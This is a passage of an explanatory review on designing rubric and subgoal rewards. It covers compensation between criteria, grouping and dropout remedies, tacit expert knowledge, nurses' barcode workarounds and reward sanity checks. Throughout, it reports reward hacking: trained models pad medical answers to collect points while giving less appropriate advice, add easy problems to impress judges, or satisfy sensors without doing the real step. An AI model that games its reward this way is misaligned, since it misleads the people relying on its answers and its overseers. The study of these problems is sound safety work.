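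*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its result as a challenge to Mahmoud and colleagues, who attributed the problem to missing criteria. The last row of the table supports their explanation more than that framing suggests. The extra criterion required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and adding it to the ordinary sum recovered almost as much as grouping did. The researchers don't count it as part of their method because it is nearly the same as what the physicians' criteria check. That is a fair reason to exclude it when judging the method, but the improvement is also what one would expect if the original rubric had left out something important. Missing criteria and compensation probably both matter.

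Giving critical criteria more weight may fail partly because a weight doesn't fully determine a criterion's influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study judges that give graded scores instead of a yes or no. If two criteria have equal weights, but a judge's score typically rises by 30 when a response recommends urgent care and by 10 when it mentions fluids, the first criterion has three times the influence.

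Equalising these gaps made the rankings worse. With one judge, the share of response sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the noise around it. Fan and colleagues get better rankings by limiting how far any one criterion can separate two responses. But they call a ranking correct when the response that meets more criteria comes first, and the example of the feverish baby is a reason to doubt that standard.

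### A list without a plan

What follows is an inference, since none of these papers refers to hierarchical task analysis. A rubric looks very much like a task analysis without the plan, which sets the order of the steps and when to stop. Gunjal and colleagues want judges to be able to assess each criterion in isolation, which makes marking easier but also removes any link between criteria. On the hospital ward, a nurse scored by a weighted sum would get credit for using the prescribed route and recording the dose even if the drug went to the wrong patient.

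A plan for the feverish baby might be "decide whether this could be an emergency; if so, say that first and stop; if the baby's age would settle it, ask". A weighted sum of criteria does not capture the order of these steps or when to stop. In another of the trained model's answers, the advice to call an ambulance came after 2,165 characters, and a criterion that checks only whether the advice appears would give it full credit. Requiring criteria to be met together stops the reminders from counting without the decision, but it does not restore the order or the stopping point.

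*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to restoring a plan, by adding two kinds of link between criteria. A prerequisite link can, for example, reduce the credit for using evidence well if the facts are wrong. An activation link can apply a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat only if the response gives medical advice.

The links reduce credit gradually. Suppose the judge gives a response 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.5 for getting the facts right, which is a strong prerequisite for using evidence. A strong prerequisite that fails completely leaves the item that depends on it with 20% of its credit. The score for evidence therefore becomes 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.54.

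With one base model, this method averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, compared with 66.4 for the weighted sum. A stricter version, which cancelled the credit when a prerequisite failed, averaged 64.0, worse than ignoring the links. The three methods ranked the same with a second base model. Strict rules are risky when judges make mistakes, because one wrong verdict on a prerequisite cancels the credit for everything that depends on it. The analyst's plan for the ward assumes that the nurse can tell whether the wristband matches the chart, but a judge model often can't determine whether a criterion holds.

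Lv and colleagues measured success mostly with benchmarks that also use criteria, so their results don't show whether a judge without a rubric would prefer the new answers. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, uses a harsher rule for a small part of its rubric, where breaking any non-negotiable criterion brings a penalty score for the whole dimension of quality it belongs to. Keeping strict rules for a few clear requirements seems a reasonable compromise.

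### Grouping criteria and adding failure clauses

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of the task, then rewrites each group as a single description. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets everything in that description. Each description ends with a failure clause, a sentence describing what would make the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

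ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum, and coverage to 35.0. Adding the criterion on relevance brought appropriateness to 43.1, still below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers point out that the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the requirements, so the trained model gains coverage even though its answers are less appropriate. A parent asking about a baby's fever may not think the extra coverage makes up for that.

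Part of the loss remains because ProRubric still adds up the group scores. In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20, the largest of which covers possible causes. Recognising the emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points, so a response that misses it can still earn 75% of the reward. Responses also remained long, at 9,800 characters on average.

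Merging everything into one group would end compensation, but it gave almost the same appropriateness, 36.9, and lower coverage. In about two-thirds of cases, all the responses to a prompt earned the same reward, so the training method had nothing to compare.

Rewriting the checklist may add little in medicine. Plain grouping with the original wording scored 34.9, and ProRubric without most of its failure clauses scored 34.5. Both are within about 2 points of the full method, a smaller difference than between repeated runs of ProRubric. The judge from another company scored plain grouping slightly higher than ProRubric. Asking a judge to read the whole checklist and give one mark, as Gunjal and colleagues had done a year earlier, worked just as well. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler methods recovered at most 3.2.

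One of the comparison models did better than all of these in medicine. It was trained to imitate responses rather than to maximize a reward, and each response was the best of six, chosen partly with a rubric. Its appropriateness score was 66.3, higher than before training, and it matched ProRubric on HealthBench's own criteria. Imitation needs good responses to copy, and this model's scores fell on multiple-choice tests in medicine and science. Even so, the result suggests that the rubric was safer to use for selecting finished responses than as a training target.

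### Changing the rubric during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, to try to stop a model from learning tricks that suit a fixed list. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can be compared fairly. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised" earns nothing for the summary on the many steps where that criterion is removed.

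To see the effect, they graded responses during training with both the training judge and a stronger one. In science, without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points, while the training judge's score stayed high. With half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's score fell by 16.4 points. Averaged over the last third of training, dropout raised the stronger judge's score from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

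Rubrics often repeat a requirement across several criteria, which makes randomly removing criteria less effective. If three criteria all cover clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further.

Dropout slows the decline without removing its cause. Yang and colleagues' analysis shows that, before rescaling, dropout keeps the responses' average advantages over one another in the same proportion. It changes the noise, which is greatest for responses whose lead comes from a single criterion. A response that makes up for a bad decision with a dozen easy points doesn't depend on any one of them, so dropout should do little to discourage it. This is an inference from the analysis, since the researchers did not measure appropriateness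 separately.

Stopping early might achieve much of the same benefit, because the best scores with and without dropout were similar. But it is hard to know when to stop without a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria during training. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the frontier judges' scores peaked.

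Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, kept the rubric fixed but changed how its scores were combined. In chat training, they found that conciseness scores fell steadily while the total rose, because criteria for other aspects of quality carried much more weight. They grouped the criteria into broad dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style, compared responses separately within each, and weighted the dimensions equally. Late in training, this method averaged 72.5 on a chat benchmark, compared with 69.5 for the better dropout setting and 67.4 for the weighted sum. In medicine, where the criteria were already more evenly spread, it did no better than dropout.

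### Checking that the content is there

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, focus on judges giving credit for things a response never says. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for check-ups and whether the answer depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit for asking.

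To find out how common this is, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and had another model delete everything a particular criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only generic remarks were deleted, the models still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. So the required content did affect the verdicts, but far less than it should have.

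Their method, MetaRubric, asks the judge for three scores on each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three. This is like taking the minimum over reasoning steps, but within one criterion. If the stent answer scored 0.9, 0 and 0.8, it would get 0 for that criterion.

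MetaRubric also revises the rubric between stages of training. A vague criterion such as "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A revision takes effect only if it keeps the original meaning and brings the judge into closer agreement with a panel of stronger judges. The method gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model keeps missing, but not so much that an optional criterion outweighs an essential one.

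On the accuracy part of a difficult set of HealthBench questions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.0 with MetaRubric and 10.6 with a fixed rubric and the standard training method. A variant of the training method, without MetaRubric's changes to the reward, scored 13.3. Fan and Yoon ran each setting only once, so neither difference is reliable. A model trained from the start on the finished rubric scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8, so better rubric wording alone can't explain the improvement.

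MetaRubric deals mainly with wrong marks and vague criteria. Its reward still adds up the scores for each criterion, but it caps the total when a response makes unsupported claims and lowers it for padding. These adjustments might discourage the long answers that compensation produces, but the tests did not isolate that effect. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in a rubric before training begins, and could be combined with changes made during training.

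### Where weighted sums did less harm

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also compared four kinds of task using general criteria, such as whether the response addresses the main request first and avoids repetition. After training with a weighted sum, appropriateness fell most in medicine, by 28.9 points. It also fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

Judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model in writing, and they preferred it by a smaller margin in dialogue. In science, one judge chose the trained model in nearly every pair it could decide, while the other chose the untrained model in 90%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges seem to have disagreed about whether the extra content was worth the length.

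The researchers think that the type of criterion explains much of the pattern. A response can meet many medical criteria just by mentioning something, and when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming an item without discussing it raised the reward. A science criterion might require the derivation of a threshold energy, which a passing mention can't satisfy. The researchers don't know why writing improved. The rubrics also differed in size, with 7.5 criteria per question in science and about 30 elsewhere, and four domains are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric.

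In Xia and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on the weighted sum also beat the untrained model on all four benchmarks, even late in training. On a multiple-choice science test, where covering more points can't help, the score rose from 36.4% to 40.7%. On a benchmark for research questions, where a good answer surveys many methods and findings, the weighted sum slightly outscored ProRubric, by 62.9 to 61.1. ProRubric tended to summarise the main approaches and leave out some of the rarer ones. Each additional correct point has some value in a literature survey regardless of the others, so adding up the criteria is close to what the reader wants.

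## What if experts cannot put part of the goal into words?

Someone who wants a literature survey can usually say what would improve it, and a rubric can list those things. In other jobs, people recognise good work but can't say what makes it good. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher of science, called this tacit knowledge. His 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension* started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". According to *Tacit knowledge* (2020), an essay on Polanyi's idea, this defines tacit knowledge only negatively, as knowledge its owner can't tell. Recognising a face is a common example. People can pick out a brother in a crowd at once, but could hardly describe him well enough for a stranger to do it.

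A designer can't give points for a subgoal that nobody has stated. If that subgoal competes with the listed ones for time or effort, a system trained on the list is likely to neglect it, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes predicts.

### Why experts leave things unsaid

Some knowledge goes unsaid because it has become automatic. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) explains that after years of practice, surgeons perform the basic elements of an operation largely without conscious awareness, and the steps blend together. Many surgeons could have listed the steps when they were learning. An interviewer can often recover them by playing back a film of the work and asking about each moment. Experiments can reveal other automatic knowledge, as when they showed that Annett's operators relied on the sound of their machinery.

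Other knowledge goes unsaid because it seems too obvious to mention. Leahy and Siu point out that a helper asked for milk knows to look for a refrigerator and, failing that, a kitchen, but someone would have to spell this out for a robot. People can easily state such expectations when asked. The hard part is thinking of the question, which Leahy and Siu's matrix of expectations is meant to help with. They also warn that every profession has expectations that its experts don't express, citing research on scheduling in a maternity ward. Engineers would have to learn these from shadowing or demonstrations.

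Judgement that depends on the whole situation is the hardest knowledge to get from experts. An interviewer can collect some past cases and the cues that alert a neonatal nurse to a sick infant, but still not know how to combine the cues. Ten cues that are each present or absent form 1,024 combinations, and real cues vary by degree. No interviewer can ask about every combination, even though the nurse can judge whichever one turns up.

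A single skill can involve more than one of these. For example, a surgeon's sense of how hard to push an instrument is automatic and also depends on the patient.

### What surgeons leave out

Researchers have measured these omissions mostly in surgery, where trainees depend on experts' explanations. Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, while each taught a colonoscopy (an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera) to trainees who only watched. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible.

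An analyst then went through the film with each surgeon in a structured interview. From the interviews, the researchers drew up lists of 26 essential steps and 16 decision points, and checked how many of them each surgeon had mentioned while teaching:

| Surgeon | Steps: said what to do | Steps: explained how to do it | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
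| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

One decision point is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. A trainee who reads this learns that there is a limit, but not how to feel it. The interview shows that surgeons make this judgement, but to score the step, a reward designer would also have to know how much force is too much for a particular patient.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the throat that lets a patient breathe. The researchers filmed three surgeons teaching the procedure and interviewed three others to help create a standard list of 46 items. On average, the filmed surgeons left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the background knowledge and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform only 13% of the actions.

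When the same surgeons later described the procedure in interviews, they covered an average of 20 of the 46 items unprompted and 31 when prompted with structured questions. Even with prompting, they missed a third of the list on average, which is a good reason to interview several experts.

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Four described it from memory, five had instruments and visual aids, and one had a structured interview. The surgeons working from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The description from the structured interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than the others, but only one surgeon was interviewed, and that surgeon may simply have been good at explaining things.

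These studies are small, and Sullivan and colleagues relied on a single analyst and on a list that came from the same three surgeons. Some omissions may be harmless in teaching, since a trainee beside the surgeon can see much of what the surgeon doesn't say. But the percentages could understate the problem, because every item on the lists is something an expert eventually put into words. The studies therefore mainly measure what experts forget to mention, and leave out knowledge that nobody managed to state.

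### Does the recovered knowledge matter?

The details that interviews recover seem to matter, because teaching them improves results. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon found that training based on cognitive task analysis had an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations over other training, although the advantage varied considerably with the interview method and the setting. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average trainee ahead of about 81% of the comparison group.

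Part of that advantage could come from better lessons rather than better knowledge, because people who take the trouble to interview experts may also design their courses more carefully. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* examined this by analysing the teaching materials from both halves of an experiment. The more specific content from the interviews explained more of the difference than how the designers presented it.

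This is good evidence that structured interviews recover useful knowledge, but weaker evidence that they recover enough to define a reward, because the trainees were people. A person who learns 31 of 46 items can fill some of the gaps with common sense, whereas a system trained on points for those 31 items earns nothing for doing the other 15.

The interviews also take a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on one procedure, and cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise. Researchers have therefore tried having AI systems conduct the interviews. *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson, 2025) describes a study of transport work in which AI-led interviews took 10 minutes and human-led ones took 35. The maps of experts' concepts made from the AI-led interviews lacked 20% to 30% of the concepts that human interviewers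 had found. On average, 19% to 32% of the AI-generated content was material the expert had never mentioned.

Johnson reports these figures second-hand, in a review with at least one blank citation, so they are tentative. If they are accurate, the invented material might worry a reward designer more than the omissions, because a system could earn points for a criterion that no expert holds.

### Do experts work by subgoals at all?

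An interviewer who tries to recover missing steps assumes the expert is still following them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart rejected this assumption in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*. In their account, beginners follow rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. Experts have met so many situations that they usually see what to do without applying a rule. An expert pressed for rules tends to give the ones beginners use.

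The Dreyfus brothers described Air Force instructors who taught student pilots a rule for scanning the instruments and believed they followed it themselves. When psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements in simulated flight, they found that the instructors were not following that rule or, as far as the psychologists could tell, any other.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a related argument in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). In Yuan's summary (*Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, 2026), people act by responding to the material and social world as events unfold, rather than by carrying out an abstract plan. Suchman's example is a canoeist who studies a stretch of rapids and plans a route. The plan helps the canoeist start in a good position, but getting through the rapids then depends on skill the plan does not describe.

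Suchman also watched people use a photocopier with a help program that compared their actions with an expected sequence. The machine could detect only a few of those actions. When people misunderstood an instruction but happened to do something that matched the expected sequence, the program went on to the next instruction without detecting the misunderstanding. A reward for subgoals has the same weakness if it relies on sensors that detect whether a step has occurred but not whether it made sense.

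People who use cognitive task analysis can accept much of this. Klein and MacGregor also deny that a list of component skills explains expertise, which is why their interviews collect incidents and cues. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) applied such analyses to three kinds of scientific work. They concede that the rules for using tacit knowledge are often hard to define, and they cite advice to keep a person involved in work that depends on it, with AI gathering and combining information. The defenders' best evidence is the training results, because a description that misrepresents how an expert thinks can still help a novice.

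A reward doesn't have to describe how an expert thinks. We can rank two football teams by the score of their match without explaining how anyone plays. So experts' inability to put part of the goal into words matters little when the reward is for a result that someone can measure. It matters more for subgoal rewards, because each subgoal assumes that good work passes through a particular point, and the reward penalises a skilled person who sensibly skips it.

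### When nurses worked around the steps

Hospitals have imposed steps of this kind on skilled people. With a barcode system, a nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and a computer checks both against the order and signals any mismatch. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff at five hospitals used such systems. They watched nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and read the computer logs. They found 15 types of workaround. Seven left out a step, one changed the sequence of steps, and seven added or altered a step.

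They traced the workarounds to 31 causes, of which 12 were organisational, 11 were technological, three concerned the task, three the surroundings and two the patients. For example, patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered some of the barcodes, batteries died, and carts didn't fit through doorways.

In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of 307,698 drug administrations and 4.2% of 142,203 patient checks. These rates don't measure how often nurses used workarounds, because the log would show an override for a drug with a torn label even if the nurse had checked it carefully by eye, but would show none if a nurse scanned a spare copy of a wristband.

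Direct observation gives a better idea of the rate. van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, had observers follow 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew someone was watching but not exactly what the observers were recording. The nurses used at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 drug administrations. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on shifts with six or more patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer, which suggests lack of time was a major reason.

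Koppel and colleagues write that a workaround can be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, and that none of those they identified was malicious. They did not measure harm to patients, but their examples differ in what they did for the patient and for the record:

| What the nurse did | What it meant for the patient | What the record showed |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an urgent drug without scanning it | Faster treatment, without the computer's check | An override |
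| Did not wake a patient to scan the wristband | Uninterrupted sleep, without the computer's check | An override |
| Scanned a copy of the wristband on a doorjamb | No check that this was the right patient | A successful match |
| Scanned one package several times for a dose in several packages | Possibly the wrong drug or strength | A full, verified dose |
| Recorded a drug before the patient had swallowed it | Possibly no drug | A completed dose |

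In the first two rows, the nurse broke procedure for the patient's sake, and the record shows an exception. In the other three, the nurse did what the record required but not what the step was for, and the record looks perfect. These three closely resemble specification gaming, although the nurses were trying to save time rather than earn a reward. A reward based on the scanner's log would be higher for the nurse who scanned the doorjamb than for the one who let a patient sleep.

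Removing the steps would not have been the right solution either. Over a later year at the four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change what they were doing, for instance by switching to the right drug or patient. That is nearly four such alerts for every 1,000 times a nurse gave a drug or identified a patient.

The override function also revealed exceptions that the designers hadn't known about. Because the system asked for a reason, the logs included patients who were asleep, breastfeeding, in isolation or under sterile drapes. Any nurse could have listed these exceptions beforehand, but probably wouldn't have thought to. Letting experts refuse a step and say why is therefore an easy way to find norms that seem too obvious to mention. It would be less reliable if the one refusing were a system trained on the reward, which could learn to give whatever reason excused it.

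### Showing the work

A designer can also ask experts to demonstrate what they can't describe. A system can then copy their actions, or infer a reward that would explain them and train on that reward. Copying did well in Uesato and colleagues' maths experiment and in the medical comparison with rubric rewards.

Yuan argues that demonstrations show what an expert does but not how the expert interprets the situation. Suppose two nurses withhold the same drug, one because the patient's breathing has changed and the other because the dose on the chart looks wrong. The recordings may look identical, but the nurses would treat the next patient differently. Yuan proposes modelling how experts resolve conflicts between their commitments, such as efficiency and craftsmanship, and how resolving them produces stable priorities. The proposal is theoretical, and anyone who applied it would still have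 to infer those commitments from what experts say and do.

Rare situations may also be missing from the recordings. If a wristband and a chart disagree once in 1,000 rounds, there is a 61% chance that 500 recorded rounds contain no disagreement (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). A system trained on those rounds would have examples of nurses checking wristbands, but none of the mismatches the checks are meant to catch. It would also copy the experts' faults, such as the incomplete identity checks that Jo and colleagues recorded.

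A system that only copies demonstrations has no score to exploit, though it can copy the wrong feature of them. If the designer infers a reward from the demonstrations, gaming becomes possible again. The inferred reward might give credit for turning towards the wristband, since every nurse in the recordings did so. A robot could then earn that credit by turning towards each wristband without reading it.

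Leahy and Siu recommend research on inferring the constraints behind a demonstration rather than the exact movements. A robot that had learned "keep the drug away from unidentified patients" could take a new route around the ward. They note that people will probably find it harder to check a robot's behaviour against constraints than against one particular path.

### Comparing whole results

Experts can often tell which of two results is better even if they can't say why. A standard way to turn such choices into a reward gives each result a score, r, and assumes that the chance of an expert preferring A to B is:

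P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores differ by 1, the expert should choose the higher-scoring result about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Training fits the scores to the choices people made, then rewards the system for results the model scores highly.

A comparison shows which option the expert chose, but not why. Suppose a doctor compares pairs of discharge summaries, and the more accurate summary in each pair is also longer. The doctor's choices could equally reflect a preference for length or for accuracy. If length is easier to increase than accuracy, the trained system will probably write longer summaries. The designer needs pairs in which the shorter summary is more accurate, but won't know to look for them without already suspecting the problem.

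People who compare results can also judge only what they see, which is why the simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera earned its reward. A doctor who compares two finished charts can't tell whether the nurse asked for consent in time. Showing the doctor the whole procedure would help but take much longer.

### Giving one overall mark

An expert, or a model standing in for one, can instead give each result a single mark without criteria. The mark can then reflect how qualities work together, such as whether extra detail in an answer distracts from urgent advice. This also avoids the problem of easy points on a checklist making up for a missed decision.

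But a single mark is hard to interpret, and one doctor's 7 may be another's 5. Plain marks also did worse than rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' training experiment. Judges without a rubric disagreed sharply about the science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

A system can game an overall mark through anything that impresses the judge. Rahman and colleagues' maths model did this by adding an easy problem to the end of its answer. A human expert would probably have noticed, but experts can't mark everything. If training required marks for 16 answers to each of 8,000 questions, an expert spending a minute on each answer would need more than 2,100 hours for one pass.

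Designers therefore usually train a model to predict the expert's judgement. The model may learn some of what the expert couldn't put into words, which a written list can't capture. But it is still a proxy, and its gaps are harder to find. A doctor can notice that a checklist omits allergies, but can't check a model trained on thousands of preferences by reading it the same way.

Designers can write down the conditions that experts state clearly, such as confirming identity and asking for consent, and use comparisons for the rest. If a doctor prefers the answer with the lower checklist score, an interviewer can ask why, and the doctor may name a criterion that nobody had listed. If the doctor still can't name one after many pairs, that part of the goal probably has to stay with human judges.

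## Can a set of subgoals be tested for loopholes before training?

Once experts have put part of a goal into words, a designer can check whether a reward agrees with it before training a system on that reward. The simplest checks need only a few imagined runs and some arithmetic. The delivery robot's table of returns was one such check, and it showed that fumbling endlessly would earn more reward than making five deliveries.

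### Crashing or staying parked

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out eight sanity checks for rewards and applies them to 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
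| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two runs differently from people | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours a gamble that people would refuse | All 9 |
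| Learnable loopholes | A trained system misbehaves in a way the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until a system behaved well | All 8 whose researchers described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem, such as when a run ends | 9 of 10 |

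For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. One of the rewards came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of speed gained, and deducts 2 for moving fully into the other lane and less than a thousandth of a point for collision damage. On a 1 km trip at 60 km/h, the car that crashes scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, the parked car scores 0, and a car that arrives safely scores 1,003. Each metre works like a small subgoal, and the car has completed 500 of them when it crashes.

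Two of the nine rewards ranked the crash below staying parked, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk these would accept. One was for crossing a junction. It deducts 0.01 every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and gives 1 for reaching the other side. A four-second crossing returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. If the car crosses safely with probability p, driving and waiting are equally good when:

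0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 0.835, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would favour driving with a crash about every kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. These figures depend on assumed trip lengths and speeds, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but more realistic assumptions would hardly close a gap that large.

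By the same arithmetic, the CARLA reward would need a crash penalty of about 2 million points to favour staying parked over driving that completes fewer than 2,000 trips per crash. With a penalty that large, an untrained agent might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves.

Knox and colleagues also found a problem with partial credit. Suppose a car earns credit for the proportion of the route it completes. A service that always drops passengers halfway then earns the same average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. They would rather use the service that cancels.

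The check for unsafe shaping is harder to apply to subgoals. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and allow exceptions only for good reasons. Asking for consent before an injection is one such exception. Designers can use the check to identify subgoals that need a justification, but not to judge whether the justification is good.

### Asking how each step could go wrong

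Someone has to think of the runs to compare. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) is a method for deriving possible failures from a task analysis. Lane and colleagues used it in their study of the bedside task. *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* (Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft, 2022) describes the procedure in detail.

Seven pharmacists classified each lowest-level step in a task analysis of prescription dispensing as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection. Each type has its own list of possible errors, 24 in all. A check, for example, can be omitted, incomplete, mistimed, made on the wrong object, or the wrong check. For each plausible error, the pharmacists described the consequence and any later step that might catch it, rated how likely and how serious the error was, and suggested remedies. They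 found 88 possible errors, and the largest group was omitted checks, with 19.

SHERPA predicts human errors. Using it to examine a reward is a proposal that Ashour and colleagues did not test. For each error, the designer would also ask whether the system would still earn its points.

Suppose a nursing robot earns a point for step 3.1.2 of the bedside task when its scanner reads a wristband that matches the name the patient gave, and another for step 4.1 when a dose and time appear in a patient's record.

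| Step | Error | What the robot might do | Does it earn the point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1.2 Compare the answer with the wristband | Omitted | Ignore the wristband | No |
| | Incomplete | Compare only surnames, on a ward with two patients called Jones | Yes, if a surname counts as a match |
| | Wrong object | Scan a spare copy of the wristband | Yes |
| | Mistimed | Scan the wristband after giving the drug | Yes, unless the reward tracks the order |
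| 4.1 Record the dose and the time | Omitted | Write nothing | No |
| | Wrong action | Copy the dose from the chart without checking what the patient took | Yes |
| | Wrong object | Write in another patient's record | Yes, if any record counts |
| | Mistimed | Record the dose before the patient swallows it | Yes |

Of the errors in the table, only omission, the pharmacists' most common, always loses the point. Nurses in Koppel and colleagues' study had already scanned copied wristbands and recorded drugs too early. Detecting a copied wristband would take a better sensor. Lane (2006) designed a bracelet with a programmable chip that links patients to their prescribed drugs, described in *Conveying Meaning Through Design in a Safety Critical Medical System*. The chip would at least be harder to copy than a printed barcode.

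The method would need two changes. The pharmacists in Ashour and colleagues' study thought they were unlikely to skip checking a medicine's name, no doubt partly because they know what a wrong medicine can do. A system trained on points has no such reason to do the check, so the designer should replace the likelihood rating with an estimate of how much each shortcut would gain. The error list also has no entry for repeating a check, since people gain nothing by doing so. The designer would have to add entries for repeating a step, undoing a step to redo it, and creating the need for a step, for example by causing a mismatch between records.

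How the analyst classifies a step affects which errors they find. They could classify recording a dose as communication instead of action, and might then miss the early entry because the errors listed for communication do not include bad timing. An analyst who goes through steps one at a time can also miss errors in the plan, such as finding the right chart but giving the dose prepared from the wrong one.

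### Editing answers to see what earns points

A designer can test a language model's reward on real text. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in several ways and recorded how the reward changed. The table gives the average change on a 100-point scale for an ordinary weighted sum of the criteria, for the same criteria in groups that must be met together, and for ProRubric, which also rewrites the groups and adds failure clauses.

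| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice changed the reward no more than harmless rewording did. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops this advice and names one extra item gains 6.4 points. The researchers could measure this compensation between criteria without training anything. The test also shows a weakness in their own remedy, ProRubric, which deducts only 2.2 points when the most important advice is deleted.

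In science, the naming edit would have been falsely reassuring. It left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers and lowered it by 0.8 on average, yet training on the weighted sum still made the answers less appropriate. A different edit did expose the problem, since adding correct, relevant but unrequested material raised the reward by 10.8. But the same edit raised the reward by 18.9 in writing, where training made the answers more appropriate. An edit can show what a reward encourages, but not how far training will move answers in that direction or whether they will get worse.

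The researchers also knew roughly where to look for loopholes, because they chose edits to resemble what trained models do. A designer with a new reward wouldn't have that advantage.

### Measuring agreement with an expert

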